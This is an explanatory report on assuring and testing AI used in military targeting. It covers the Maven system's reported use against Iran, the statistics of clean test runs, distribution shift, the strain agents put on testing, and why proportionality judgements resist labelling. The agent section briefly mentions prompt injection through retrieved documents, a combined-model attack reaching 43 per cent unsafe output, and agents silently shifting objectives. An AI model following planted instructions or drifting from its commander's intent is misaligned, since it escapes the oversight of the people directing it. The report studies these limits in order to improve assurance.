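# Assurance for military AI beyond passing tests, including human judgement in targeting

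## What military AI is tested for and what assurance means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank those targets, match weapons to them and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that such a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Tests supply some of the evidence. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that proponents of these systems promise more accurate operations and better compliance with the law of war. That promise concerns combat, where conditions differ from those on a test range and the correct answer is often a legal or moral judgement.

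The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage.

### The targeting process and where AI enters it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the main American doctrine on the subject, describes targeting as choosing and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to each. A target is anything that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. It can be a building, a person, a vehicle, an organisation or even a virtual object. Armed forces divide the work in different ways. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course guide has six phases, which run from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. For targets that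 appear during operations, NATO (2016) doctrine gives the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In plain terms, staff find an object, identify it, nominate it, assess the legality of an attack and the likely civilian harm, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result. Some of these steps overlap in practice.

Militaries first used AI in targeting to find possible targets, because sensors collect far more than people can watch. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In Maven, computer-vision models scan satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The system also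 combines radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

To identify an object, staff must establish what it is and what it does. *JP 3-60* separates physical characteristics, such as shape, size and heat, from functional ones, such as current activity and role, and warns that function is often hard to discern. A vision model works from physical characteristics. It can label a long vehicle with a tube on its back as a missile launcher, but analysts usually have to infer from other intelligence whether a particular warehouse holds rockets this month. Analysts also review the labels that Maven's models produce.

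A nomination is a target proposed for human approval. Traditionally, a staff section proposed the target and explained how attacking it would serve one of the commander's objectives. Software can now do much of the sorting. Since late 2024, Maven has included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at first Anthropic's Claude. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use Maven to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. Even when a person approves every strike, the ranking affects which targets that person looks at first and which they never see.

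Legal advisers and specialists in civilian harm then review the nomination, checking it against the no-strike list and estimating who else an attack would hurt. Less is publicly known about AI's use at this stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, with optional AI that scans reports and other unstructured text for signs of civilians near a target. A commander with the right authority approves or refuses the nomination. Some sensitive targets, including those with a high probability of civilian damage or political repercussions, go to the president or the secretary of defense.

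For the strike, Maven proposes available aircraft and other assets and ranks them by time, distance and fuel, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. Afterwards, staff watch the effects through surveillance feeds. Klare writes that the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A mistaken damage report can therefore lead to a new target nomination.

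### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) takes essentially the same definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross. An example of such a weapon would be a drone that a crew launches towards an area, where it searches for radar emitters and dives on any it finds.

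The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compares autonomous weapons and decision-support systems by their place in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution of a mission, while decision-support systems serve several phases, so an error in recommendation software can enter long before anyone chooses a weapon. SIPRI adds that the distinction can blur in practice. An officer who has a few seconds per target nomination and sees only what the software displays still formally makes the decision but may add little to it. Calling a system "decision-support" therefore doesn't establish how well human approval works as a safeguard, which is an empirical question.

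### The three legal rules in outline

The law of war applies whichever kind of system a force uses. Three of its rules govern attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An ordinary building becomes a military objective only if its location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time.

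Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could expect at the time of the decision, so it cannot be determined by counting the dead afterwards.

The duty of precaution requires attackers to take feasible care to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

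None of these is a visible property of an object. The same building can be a barracks one year and a school the next, and a strike that is lawful at midnight may be unlawful at noon. The lists that staff keep don't match the law exactly either. National comments in the NATO doctrine point out that an entity may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons alone, so attacking it would not necessarily break the law. Nor does a target's absence from the list make it lawful, so software that checks nominations against the list does useful clerical work but does not assess whether a strike is legal.

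### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Countries and professions use terms such as "testing" and "evaluation" differently. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws the clearest distinctions for this report. Testing generates data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. The decision to field the system is separate from both, because the authority making it also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

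Published figures for Maven show why it helps to distinguish test data from evaluation. In tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks. Those percentages are test data. Judging whether 60 per cent is good enough is evaluation, and the answer depends on the use. It may be ample for pointing analysts to places worth checking, but it would be alarming as the basis for a strike. The percentage also counts a missed launcher and a bus mistaken for a launcher as one error each, although the two differ greatly in seriousness. CSIS quotes another result from the corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000.

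The public record mostly covers recognition accuracy, speed and staffing. All three are worth knowing, but none measures how often an approved attack was lawful. The accuracy figures are also two years old. The War on the Rocks commentary says that the department has no independent way to benchmark whether the gap with human analysts has narrowed, so an outsider cannot assume that it persists or that it has closed.

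Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, defines verification as checking a system against its specification and validation as checking it against the user's need. Suppose a specification requires software that finds 90 per cent of launchers in a fixed set of desert images. Software that finds 92 per cent passes verification, but it may still fail validation if the user needs to avoid hitting water tankers on city streets. Dstl uses "test" more narrowly than Richard and colleagues do, for a pass-or-fail check of one function, and "evaluation" for an overall judgement based on many tests and experimental use. Richard and colleagues' broader usage fits AI better because many AI tests produce an error rate with no natural pass mark.

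### Assurance and the assurance case

Dstl says assurance gives decision-makers a reasoned level of confidence, not a guarantee. The level they need rises with the risk, which depends on how likely failure is, how bad the consequences are, and how widely and for how long people use the system. Evidence can come from the development process (such as who labelled the training images and who checked the labels) or from the finished product, often through tests. Dstl also wants developers to look for evidence against their own system by trying to make it misbehave. It suggests that developers who find none have probably not looked hard enough.

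An assurance case puts this material into a structured document of three parts. An invented example for software that nominates buildings:

- Claim: in the stated region, during the next three months, fewer than one nomination in a thousand will be a civilian building with no military use.
- Evidence: in 10,000 trial nominations, investigators with independent information found two such buildings.
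- Argument: the trial used the same software, data feeds, analysts and types of building as the coming operation, so its error rate is a fair guide to the error rate in use.

The argument, which links the evidence to the claim, is the part people most easily leave out. Richard and colleagues observe that claims without evidence give unfounded confidence, and that evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing. If both are present but the link between them is unsound, the result looks like assurance even though nobody has examined the inference. In the example, if the satellite supplier changed a week after the trial, the claim and the evidence would stay the same but the argument would no longer hold. A real assurance case contains many such claims, each with its own support.

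Much also depends on what the testers tested. Richard and colleagues separate three levels. The model is the trained AI that interprets inputs and selects outputs. The agent is that model together with the software around it, such as memory, tools and a loop that lets it take successive steps. The deployed system, or fielded system, includes the operators, the organisation, the data feeds and the procedures. A language model may answer questions well in isolation but do worse as an agent, because an agent chooses which databases to consult and each output becomes the input to the next step. An agent that works well may still be part of a fielded system where analysts have no time to read its output. These concerns are current. In June 2026 the Department of War announced "Agent Network", a capability in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders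 with options.

The distinction also helps readers avoid assuming that a system is unchanged because its name is. Maven kept its name while its language models changed. After a dispute over the limits that Anthropic set on the use of Claude, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. By June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had stated under oath that xAI's model Grok was in use within Project Maven, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Results from testing Maven with Claude are evidence about Maven with Grok only if someone can argue that the difference between the models does not matter.

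### Reported use against Iran in 2026

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and used these systems on a scale that makes the assurance problem urgent. Nearly every account repeats the figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave it as "more than 1,000 targets" at a press briefing on 2 March (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). He mentioned Israel's strikes separately.

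AI's part in that number is less certain. Caine did not mention AI in his prepared remarks. He credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. The CENTCOM fact sheet summarised in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) lists headquarters, ships, missile sites, command centres and air defences, and planners could have had many of these on file long before the war. A CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, confirmed that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts could concentrate on analysis and verification. According to Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026), he declined to name the tools, but anonymous sources named Maven and Claude. A Washington Post report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, connects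 Maven to the first day's strikes and cites three people familiar with the system on its role in real-time targeting and target prioritisation.

In June, Stanley said in a sworn statement that Maven "enabled" US forces to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. This is the strongest official evidence linking Maven to the strikes, but the government filed it to defend xAI's data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so it had reason to stress the software's importance. "Enabled" could also mean anything from nominating a target to displaying it on a map. The War on the Rocks commentary goes further, stating that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither Caine nor Hawkins said that, and no public count separates the targets that software first proposed from those that planners already had.

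The pace alone does not show how much the software contributed, because it also depends on aircraft, munitions and prior planning. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said the effort was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons presumably measure different things. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that Israel claimed to have hit 1,600 Hezbollah targets in Lebanon in 24 hours in September 2024.

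For the longer campaign, Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The White House called them all legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented destroyed civilian facilities. One strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Klare says AI's role in the strike is unclear, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

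Nine months into the war, former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If so, the software could have passed a test against its specification before every one of the strikes. What would justify confidence that such a system, together with the people and data it depends on, acts lawfully and ethically?

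## What a successful test proves about a system in combat

Testers run a targeting system on a set of cases and count its errors. A commander needs to infer from those results how the system will perform on the cases it meets in an operation. This inference can fail because the testers tried too few cases or because their cases differ from those in the operation. The second is the more likely cause of failure. Testers can calculate how many cases are enough, but whether those cases resemble the operation depends on the war.

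### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose software nominates buildings as military targets, and it fails when it nominates a civilian building. Let p be the chance of failure on each trial. Assume the trials are independent (one result does not affect the next) and representative (the trial cases are a fair sample of those in the operation). The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n.

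If p were 5 per cent, 300 clean trials would be a freak result, with a chance of about two in ten million. If p were 0.1 per cent, they would happen about three times in four. A clean run therefore rules out high failure rates and leaves low ones open. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

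This value is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper that recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, who asked in 1983 whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 10 per cent.

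| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Wrongful nominations still possible at 1,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

So 300 clean trials do not rule out ten wrongful nominations a day by a system working at close to the pace of the first day's strikes on Iran. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The method also works when there are a few failures. Two wrongful nominations in 10,000 trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 6 in 10,000, which would still support a claim of fewer than one in a thousand.

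Ten a day is the worst rate that is still plausible after the test, not a forecast, and the true rate could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that analysts who use such upper limits in later calculations out of caution can end up with worse decisions. If an existing procedure has a known failure rate of 0.8 per cent and new software has completed 300 trials without failure, a planner who enters the software's upper limit of 1 per cent as its failure rate will keep the old procedure, although the software is probably better. The paper favours combining the test result with everything else analysts know.

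*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a forecast for an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance that it will run for another t₀ without failure is one half. Applied to nominations, this means that after 300 trials without failure, the odds are roughly even that the first failure will come within the next 300. At 1,000 nominations a day, the system would make those 300 in about seven hours.

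### What it costs to test further

Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that someone must determine whether each answer in a test is correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer. If an investigator with independent intelligence needed an hour per nomination, checking the nominations from 30,000 trials would take about 15 working years.

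After a repair, testers can regain confidence in the software only through another long run of trials without failure. Suppose the software fails on trial 250, engineers retrain it, and it passes the next 50 trials. The testers cannot count this as 299 successful trials, because the retrained software is a different product. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

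Testing of a command and control system, software that commanders use to direct forces, also showed diminishing returns. After 40 failures and repairs, the total time on test was 22 times the system's estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Engineers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each takes longer to find.

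Both papers were about extreme reliability requirements, such as those for flight controls. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing ten copies at once until one failed would take about 114,000 years.

The arithmetic matters even if targeting software needs less reliability than that. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reproduce a scale of safety integrity levels that engineers use for safety functions. The lowest level allows a failure on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions when the function has to act, and the strictest on 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. On this scale, 300 trials without a failure are barely enough to show that a system is better than the lowest level, and 30,000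 are barely enough to show that it reaches the strictest. IEC 61508, an international safety standard that uses these levels, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate in this way.

### Why a 90 per cent accurate system can be wrong about most people it flags

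A failure rate means little unless we know what it is a rate of. Suppose software screens a district of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90 per cent of everyone else (its specificity).

The software flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters and 9,900 of the other 99,000 people, or 10 per cent. Only 900 of the 10,800 people flagged, about 8 per cent, are fighters, even though the software correctly classifies 90 per cent of the people it screens.

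A test can hide this. On a test set of 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same software flags 450 fighters and 50 civilians, so 90 per cent of its flags are right. Testers have good reason to build such a set, because a random sample of 1,000 people from the district would contain only about ten fighters. But the share of correct flags depends on how common fighters are, and they are 50 times more common in the test set than in the district.

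For nine flags in ten to be right in the district, the software could wrongly flag only 100 of the 99,000 people who are not fighters, a specificity of 99.9 per cent. If staff apply a second check with the same accuracy as the first to only the 10,800 people already flagged, 1,800 remain, and 990 of them are not fighters. Even this result assumes that the two checks err independently. If both use the same phone records, both may wrongly flag a civilian who borrowed a fighter's phone.

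### How independence and representativeness fail in war

The 3/n limit is also too low when errors cluster. Suppose the 300 test nominations cover 30 sites, with ten buildings at each, and the software tends to get all of a site right or all of it wrong. The test is then closer to 30 trials than to 300. With 30 trials, the upper limit is about 9.5 per cent, so 95 wrongful nominations a day are possible instead of ten.

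Failures come in groups during operations too. An outdated map of a former base can lead a system to wrongly nominate every building inside the old fence as a target, and a faulty model update affects every headquarters that installs it. Adding a second program only partly solves the problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, a separately written program is more likely to fail on it as well. Richard and colleagues raise the same concern about current AI, where systems built on the same one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason. Testing each system separately won't reveal these shared failures.

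Making tests representative is harder because it depends on events outside the test range. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could measure how different the two environments were. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the cases a system encounters in use differ statistically from those in its training and tests.

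A launcher detector tested on desert images may be used in a region of orchards and apartment blocks, where irrigation pipes and water tankers have some of the same shapes as launchers. The war itself also changes what sensors record. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from data on phones near cell towers. It did not account for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for children without phones. The count might be tolerable in peacetime, but after a week without electricity it would be far too low, because many people still in the area would have dead phones.

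Even a small share of unfamiliar cases can greatly increase the number of errors that remain possible after a good test result. Suppose 300 clean trials support the 1 per cent limit for familiar conditions, but 100 of the day's 1,000 nominations come from conditions that the trials never covered. The 900 familiar nominations could include nine wrongful ones. The trials set no limit for the other 100, so the total could be as high as 109. The real number would probably be much lower, but evidence for that would have to come from outside the trials.

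Khlaaf and West go further, claiming that deep neural networks, the technology behind current AI models, cannot solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data. This is too strong as a general claim, since such models often handle inputs unlike any they have seen. But a tester cannot tell from a score on familiar cases how well the model will handle unfamiliar ones, or which of them it will fail on.

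An enemy makes the problem worse than terrain does because it can design decoys and camouflage to make one object look like another, watch what draws fire, and try again. Software is particularly exposed to this because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, it fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will also hold 40, but a classifier that recognises a truck in sun and in snow may still fail on the same truck under a particular net. If that combination occurs by chance once in a million cases, random testing will almost certainly miss it. An opponent who discovers it can put the net on every truck, or drape it over a decoy beside a clinic.

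In a war, a system's failure rate can also change because the enemy has learned something. This undermines Butler and Finelli's assumption that the chance of failure per input stays constant. They add that if it changes over time, testers must estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

### What agents do to the assumptions behind testing

In the cases so far, the system stayed the same while the world around it changed, but AI agents can also change while in service. Richard and colleagues examined what this means for military testing in an August 2026 review. They screened 26 documents on the testing, assurance and certification of AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage of the system's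 life, and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen specialists.

The reviewers identified what each method assumes about the system under test, and kept only the eight assumptions that the methods' descriptions stated or directly implied. They compared these with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts from one session to the next, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. Seven of the assumptions concern the system's specifiability, stability or composability. The eighth is that a person can supervise the system. The command examples below are hypothetical and come from the reviewers.

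Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose sensible test cases. Since they cannot try everything, they sort cases into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try one from each. To do this, they need to define the system's range of behaviour beforehand. An agent that recommends how to reassign units might propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before that attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class, try only the first, and miss the one that leaves the main force exposed.

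Testers also assume that they can specify the inputs. An agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea chooses which radars and reporting networks to query, so part of its input is determined only during the run. If it consults different sources when the weather changes, a tester cannot easily tell whether the weather or the sources caused a worse result. Retrieved documents may also contain planted instructions that the model follows. Testers further assume that the set of connected databases, tools and partners stays fixed. When another country's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority, and the approved inventory is immediately out of date.

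A system is stable if its results repeat. Repeated trials are informative only if they sample the same steady process, but small early differences in an agent's run grow with each step. Two staffs that give a planning agent the same problem may receive different plans, even if neither has made a mistake. Testers therefore have to measure the whole spread of plans, because a single good plan is weak evidence about the others.

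Test results also need to stay current. Armed forces normally retest after a declared change, such as a new software version, but an agent that carries its memory from one watch to the next can change without one. In the maritime example, the relieving officer inherits the agent's earlier guesses mixed with actual observations and cannot tell them apart. Configuration records still show the same approved product, so nothing prompts a retest.

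Finally, stability requires a fixed objective. Users want an agent that coordinates several levels of command to change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but it may also change them because it has misread the commander's intent. The two changes look the same from outside, and Richard and colleagues found no established criterion for telling them apart.

Composability means that testers can infer how an assembled system will behave from tests of its parts. Suppose a planning agent delegates supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three others. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. No test of a single agent could catch this defect, because it appears only when the plans are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the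 time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved deliberate misuse and no command system, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own.

Khlaaf and West also argue that errors accumulate along the chain from finding a target to striking it, as one AI system feeds another. If each of five steps is right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. Good checks between steps would raise that figure, which is a reason to test the whole chain.

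The review is limited because Richard and colleagues ran no experiments on military agents. They infer the strain mostly by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods, most of which are older than agents in service. They found interviewees through personal contacts and read only public documents, so classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. They also leave out conventional machine learning and chatbots that answer one question at a time, so the review applies much more to a capability such as Agent Network than to the vision models that draw boxes around vehicles.

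Some of the review's points hold without an experiment. For example, a system that has accumulated weeks of memory is not in the state that the testers examined, even if its version number is the same. The review leaves open the empirical questions of how much this matters in practice and whether it leads to more wrongful nominations. It argues that narrower claims about agents may still be supportable, and does not conclude that testing them is useless.

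### When sampled evidence is enough

Defenders of military AI can reply that every weapon enters service on evidence from a sample. No army fires 30,000 missiles to show that fewer than one in 10,000 goes astray, or audits 30,000 decisions by a human targeting cell before letting it work. Requiring proof would therefore hold AI to a standard that neither other weapons nor human targeting cells meet.

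The reply is largely sound for conventional hardware, because test firings are only part of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini list other reasons for trust in engineering: designers work from a well-understood theory, build in margins beyond the stress expected in use, and change a trusted design a little at a time. A modest number of tests can then confirm what engineers already have reason to believe.

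These grounds are weaker for software. Margins give little assurance when no identifiable stress causes the failures, and a developer's good record is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of succeeding in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, the next still has a one in seven chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure similarity between software products.

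The reply can still hold for AI with a narrow job, such as a fixed model that recognises one class of warship on the open sea. Few other objects there look similar, the ship's size and shape are hard to disguise, and testers can collect images from the same sensors in the same waters. If the force also uses the model rarely and investigates each result, a few hundred trials plus knowledge of how the sensor works may be reasonable grounds for use. The reply is much weaker for software that nominates thousands of buildings in a city while the enemy adapts and the underlying model changes every few months. In that case, the justification for use has to rest mainly on the trials, and it is most doubtful that they resemble the operation.

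Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a safety threshold because, they argue, AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones. A force choosing between software and a staff section still needs to know which makes fewer wrongful nominations, so it is worth testing both on the same cases. But equal error rates would not mean equal risk, because a hundred analysts make partly different mistakes and may notice each other's, while a single model can give all of them the same mistake at once.

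None of this sets a fixed limit on what tests can establish. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set one. They say the limits depend on the system, the available evidence and what engineers know about systems of that kind. They also suggest that some systems could enter service under less stringent requirements, and the decision would then openly be about how much risk society accepts.

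Faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. A force could now run 30,000 simulated target nominations without waiting years for the cases to arise. The remaining doubts are about the simulator and the test oracle, which is the source of correct answers against which the system is judged. The correct answer for a simulated radar site is known because the simulator's author put the radar there, but when the nominated target is a building that a family and a militia both use, someone first has to decide what the correct answer is.

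## Can a test show that a targeting decision is ethical?

When a family and a militia share a building, a tester needs to know facts such as how many people sleep there and what the militia does on the ground floor. The tester also needs a judgement about whether an attack is worth the deaths it would probably cause, and two people who know all the facts may still disagree about that.

### Questions with checkable answers

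Testers can check whether software recognises a red cross on a roof by photographing marked and unmarked roofs from several heights, in dust and in shadow, and counting the crosses it misses. People looking at a clear photograph will almost always agree on whether the roof has a cross, so the test oracle is reliable.

The Australian project Athena AI set out to help with such questions. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes its classifier, which looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, signs of injury and signs of surrender, and alerts the operator that a person or object cannot be targeted. The operator also sees the software's confidence and the probability of blast damage. Ethics was part of the project from its start in 2018. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios about difficult decisions made with limited intelligence,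 and workshops of philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months in light of the software's performance and any changes in the law.

Correctly detecting whether a building carries a protective symbol does not settle whether the building is protected. A hospital without a red cross is still protected, and a marked one can lose its protection if fighters attack from it and ignore a warning to stop. An alert from Athena can therefore give an operator a reason to hold fire, but the lack of an alert is not a reason to shoot.

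Athena also looks for surrender, which is harder to label. In a staged video, the director told the actors to surrender, so the label is certain. In real footage, a man who leaves a trench with one arm raised may be giving up, signalling to a comrade or shielding his eyes. If three out of five labellers call it surrender, the answer key records what most of them thought. A high score then means that the software tends to agree with labellers, but it doesn't show that the software correctly identifies what people on the battlefield intended. The software could still be useful, because an alert prompts the operator to look again.

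Roberson and colleagues mainly explain how the team designed Athena and leave thorough testing to later work. Their favourable account of the project's ethical culture comes partly from its own participants.

Some factual questions are hard to check. A warehouse either holds rockets or doesn't, but finding out may take an informant or a visit after the war. More information would settle that question, but not whether an attack is proportionate.

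### Why proportionality resists labelling

A proportionality decision requires forecasting civilian harm, estimating the military advantage, and judging whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage.

Testers can check forecasts of civilian deaths over many strikes. If software predicts an average of two civilian deaths per strike over 100 strikes, and investigators later count 600 deaths, its forecasts were far too low. Military advantage is harder to check because it depends on the commander's plan. A bridge may have little military value until enemy reserves are about to cross it. The last part, weighing lives against progress in a war, has no unit of measurement, and the law does not supply a number. According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, "excessive" does not mean "extensive", so even a high number of expected civilian deaths does not necessarily make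 an attack unlawful.

The law judges an attack by what the commander could expect beforehand, so a strike may be lawful even if it killed 30 civilians, or unlawful even if it killed nobody. An archive of past strikes and their death tolls therefore doesn't provide the correct answers for a test. To get those answers, a developer would have to recover the intelligence, the forecast and the plan as they stood before each strike, then ask experts to judge them.

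*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how consistently experts make this judgement. Since no objective benchmark exists, the study measured whether experts agreed with each other, responded to relevant facts and ignored irrelevant ones. The participants were 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

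A summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* gives the design and the main figures. Each participant read about two possible attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. Those who accepted the target as legitimate then chose one of four answers:

- the attack is permissible only if it poses no risk to human life;
- it is permissible with almost any number of casualties;
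- it is permissible up to a number of civilian casualties that the participant fills in;
- "I cannot offer a reasoned answer".

The researchers also varied the order of the two targets, whether participants saw an unrelated number beforehand, and whether the attack was in the future or the past, none of which should make a difference.

The experts understood the principle. They were less likely than the public to choose either extreme, and they permitted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, which the public did not consistently do. The irrelevant details biased the academics as much as they did the public, but had no significant effect on the officers.

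However, the numbers varied widely. For the headquarters, the academics' median limit was 125 civilian casualties, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 450. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles differed by 100. The officers' median was 50, and the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles was 183. The officers' answers were closer together in absolute terms, but in both groups this gap was about 3.6 times the median.

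These differences would carry over into a test's answer key. If an attack on the headquarters were expected to cause 80 civilian casualties, a developer who used the academics' median as the limit would label it proportionate, while one who used the officers' median would label it excessive. Nationality matters too, because the American academics and officers gave higher limits than their counterparts elsewhere and agreed less among themselves. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, says that what is missing is a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of casualties. The team had hoped that experts could supply it, but the experts could not.

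The experiment probably overstates how much commanders would disagree about a real strike. Participants worked from short descriptions, so one may have imagined a headquarters whose loss would end the war and another a headquarters the enemy could replace in a week. A commander would have a full intelligence file and a legal adviser. But people who label test data usually work as the participants did, reading a short scenario and answering alone, so the result may be a better guide to the quality of an answer key than to that of command decisions.

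Politics can also affect the labels. The Israel Democracy Institute also summarises a 2016 experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon, in which 331 practising lawyers and legal academics each judged one of 16 versions of a plan for a targeted killing, combining four levels of importance of the goal with four levels of harm to rights. Respondents with hawkish political views judged a plan proportionate 90.9 per cent of the time, centrists 78.1 per cent and doves 52.1 per cent, even with the most extreme respondents at both ends left out. All these groups adjusted their judgements to the facts in much the same way, but from different starting points. The link with politics is a correlation, since nobody can randomly assign lawyers an ideology, but a developer who recruits labellers from one military college or one campaign group should expect the labels to reflect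 the labellers' politics.

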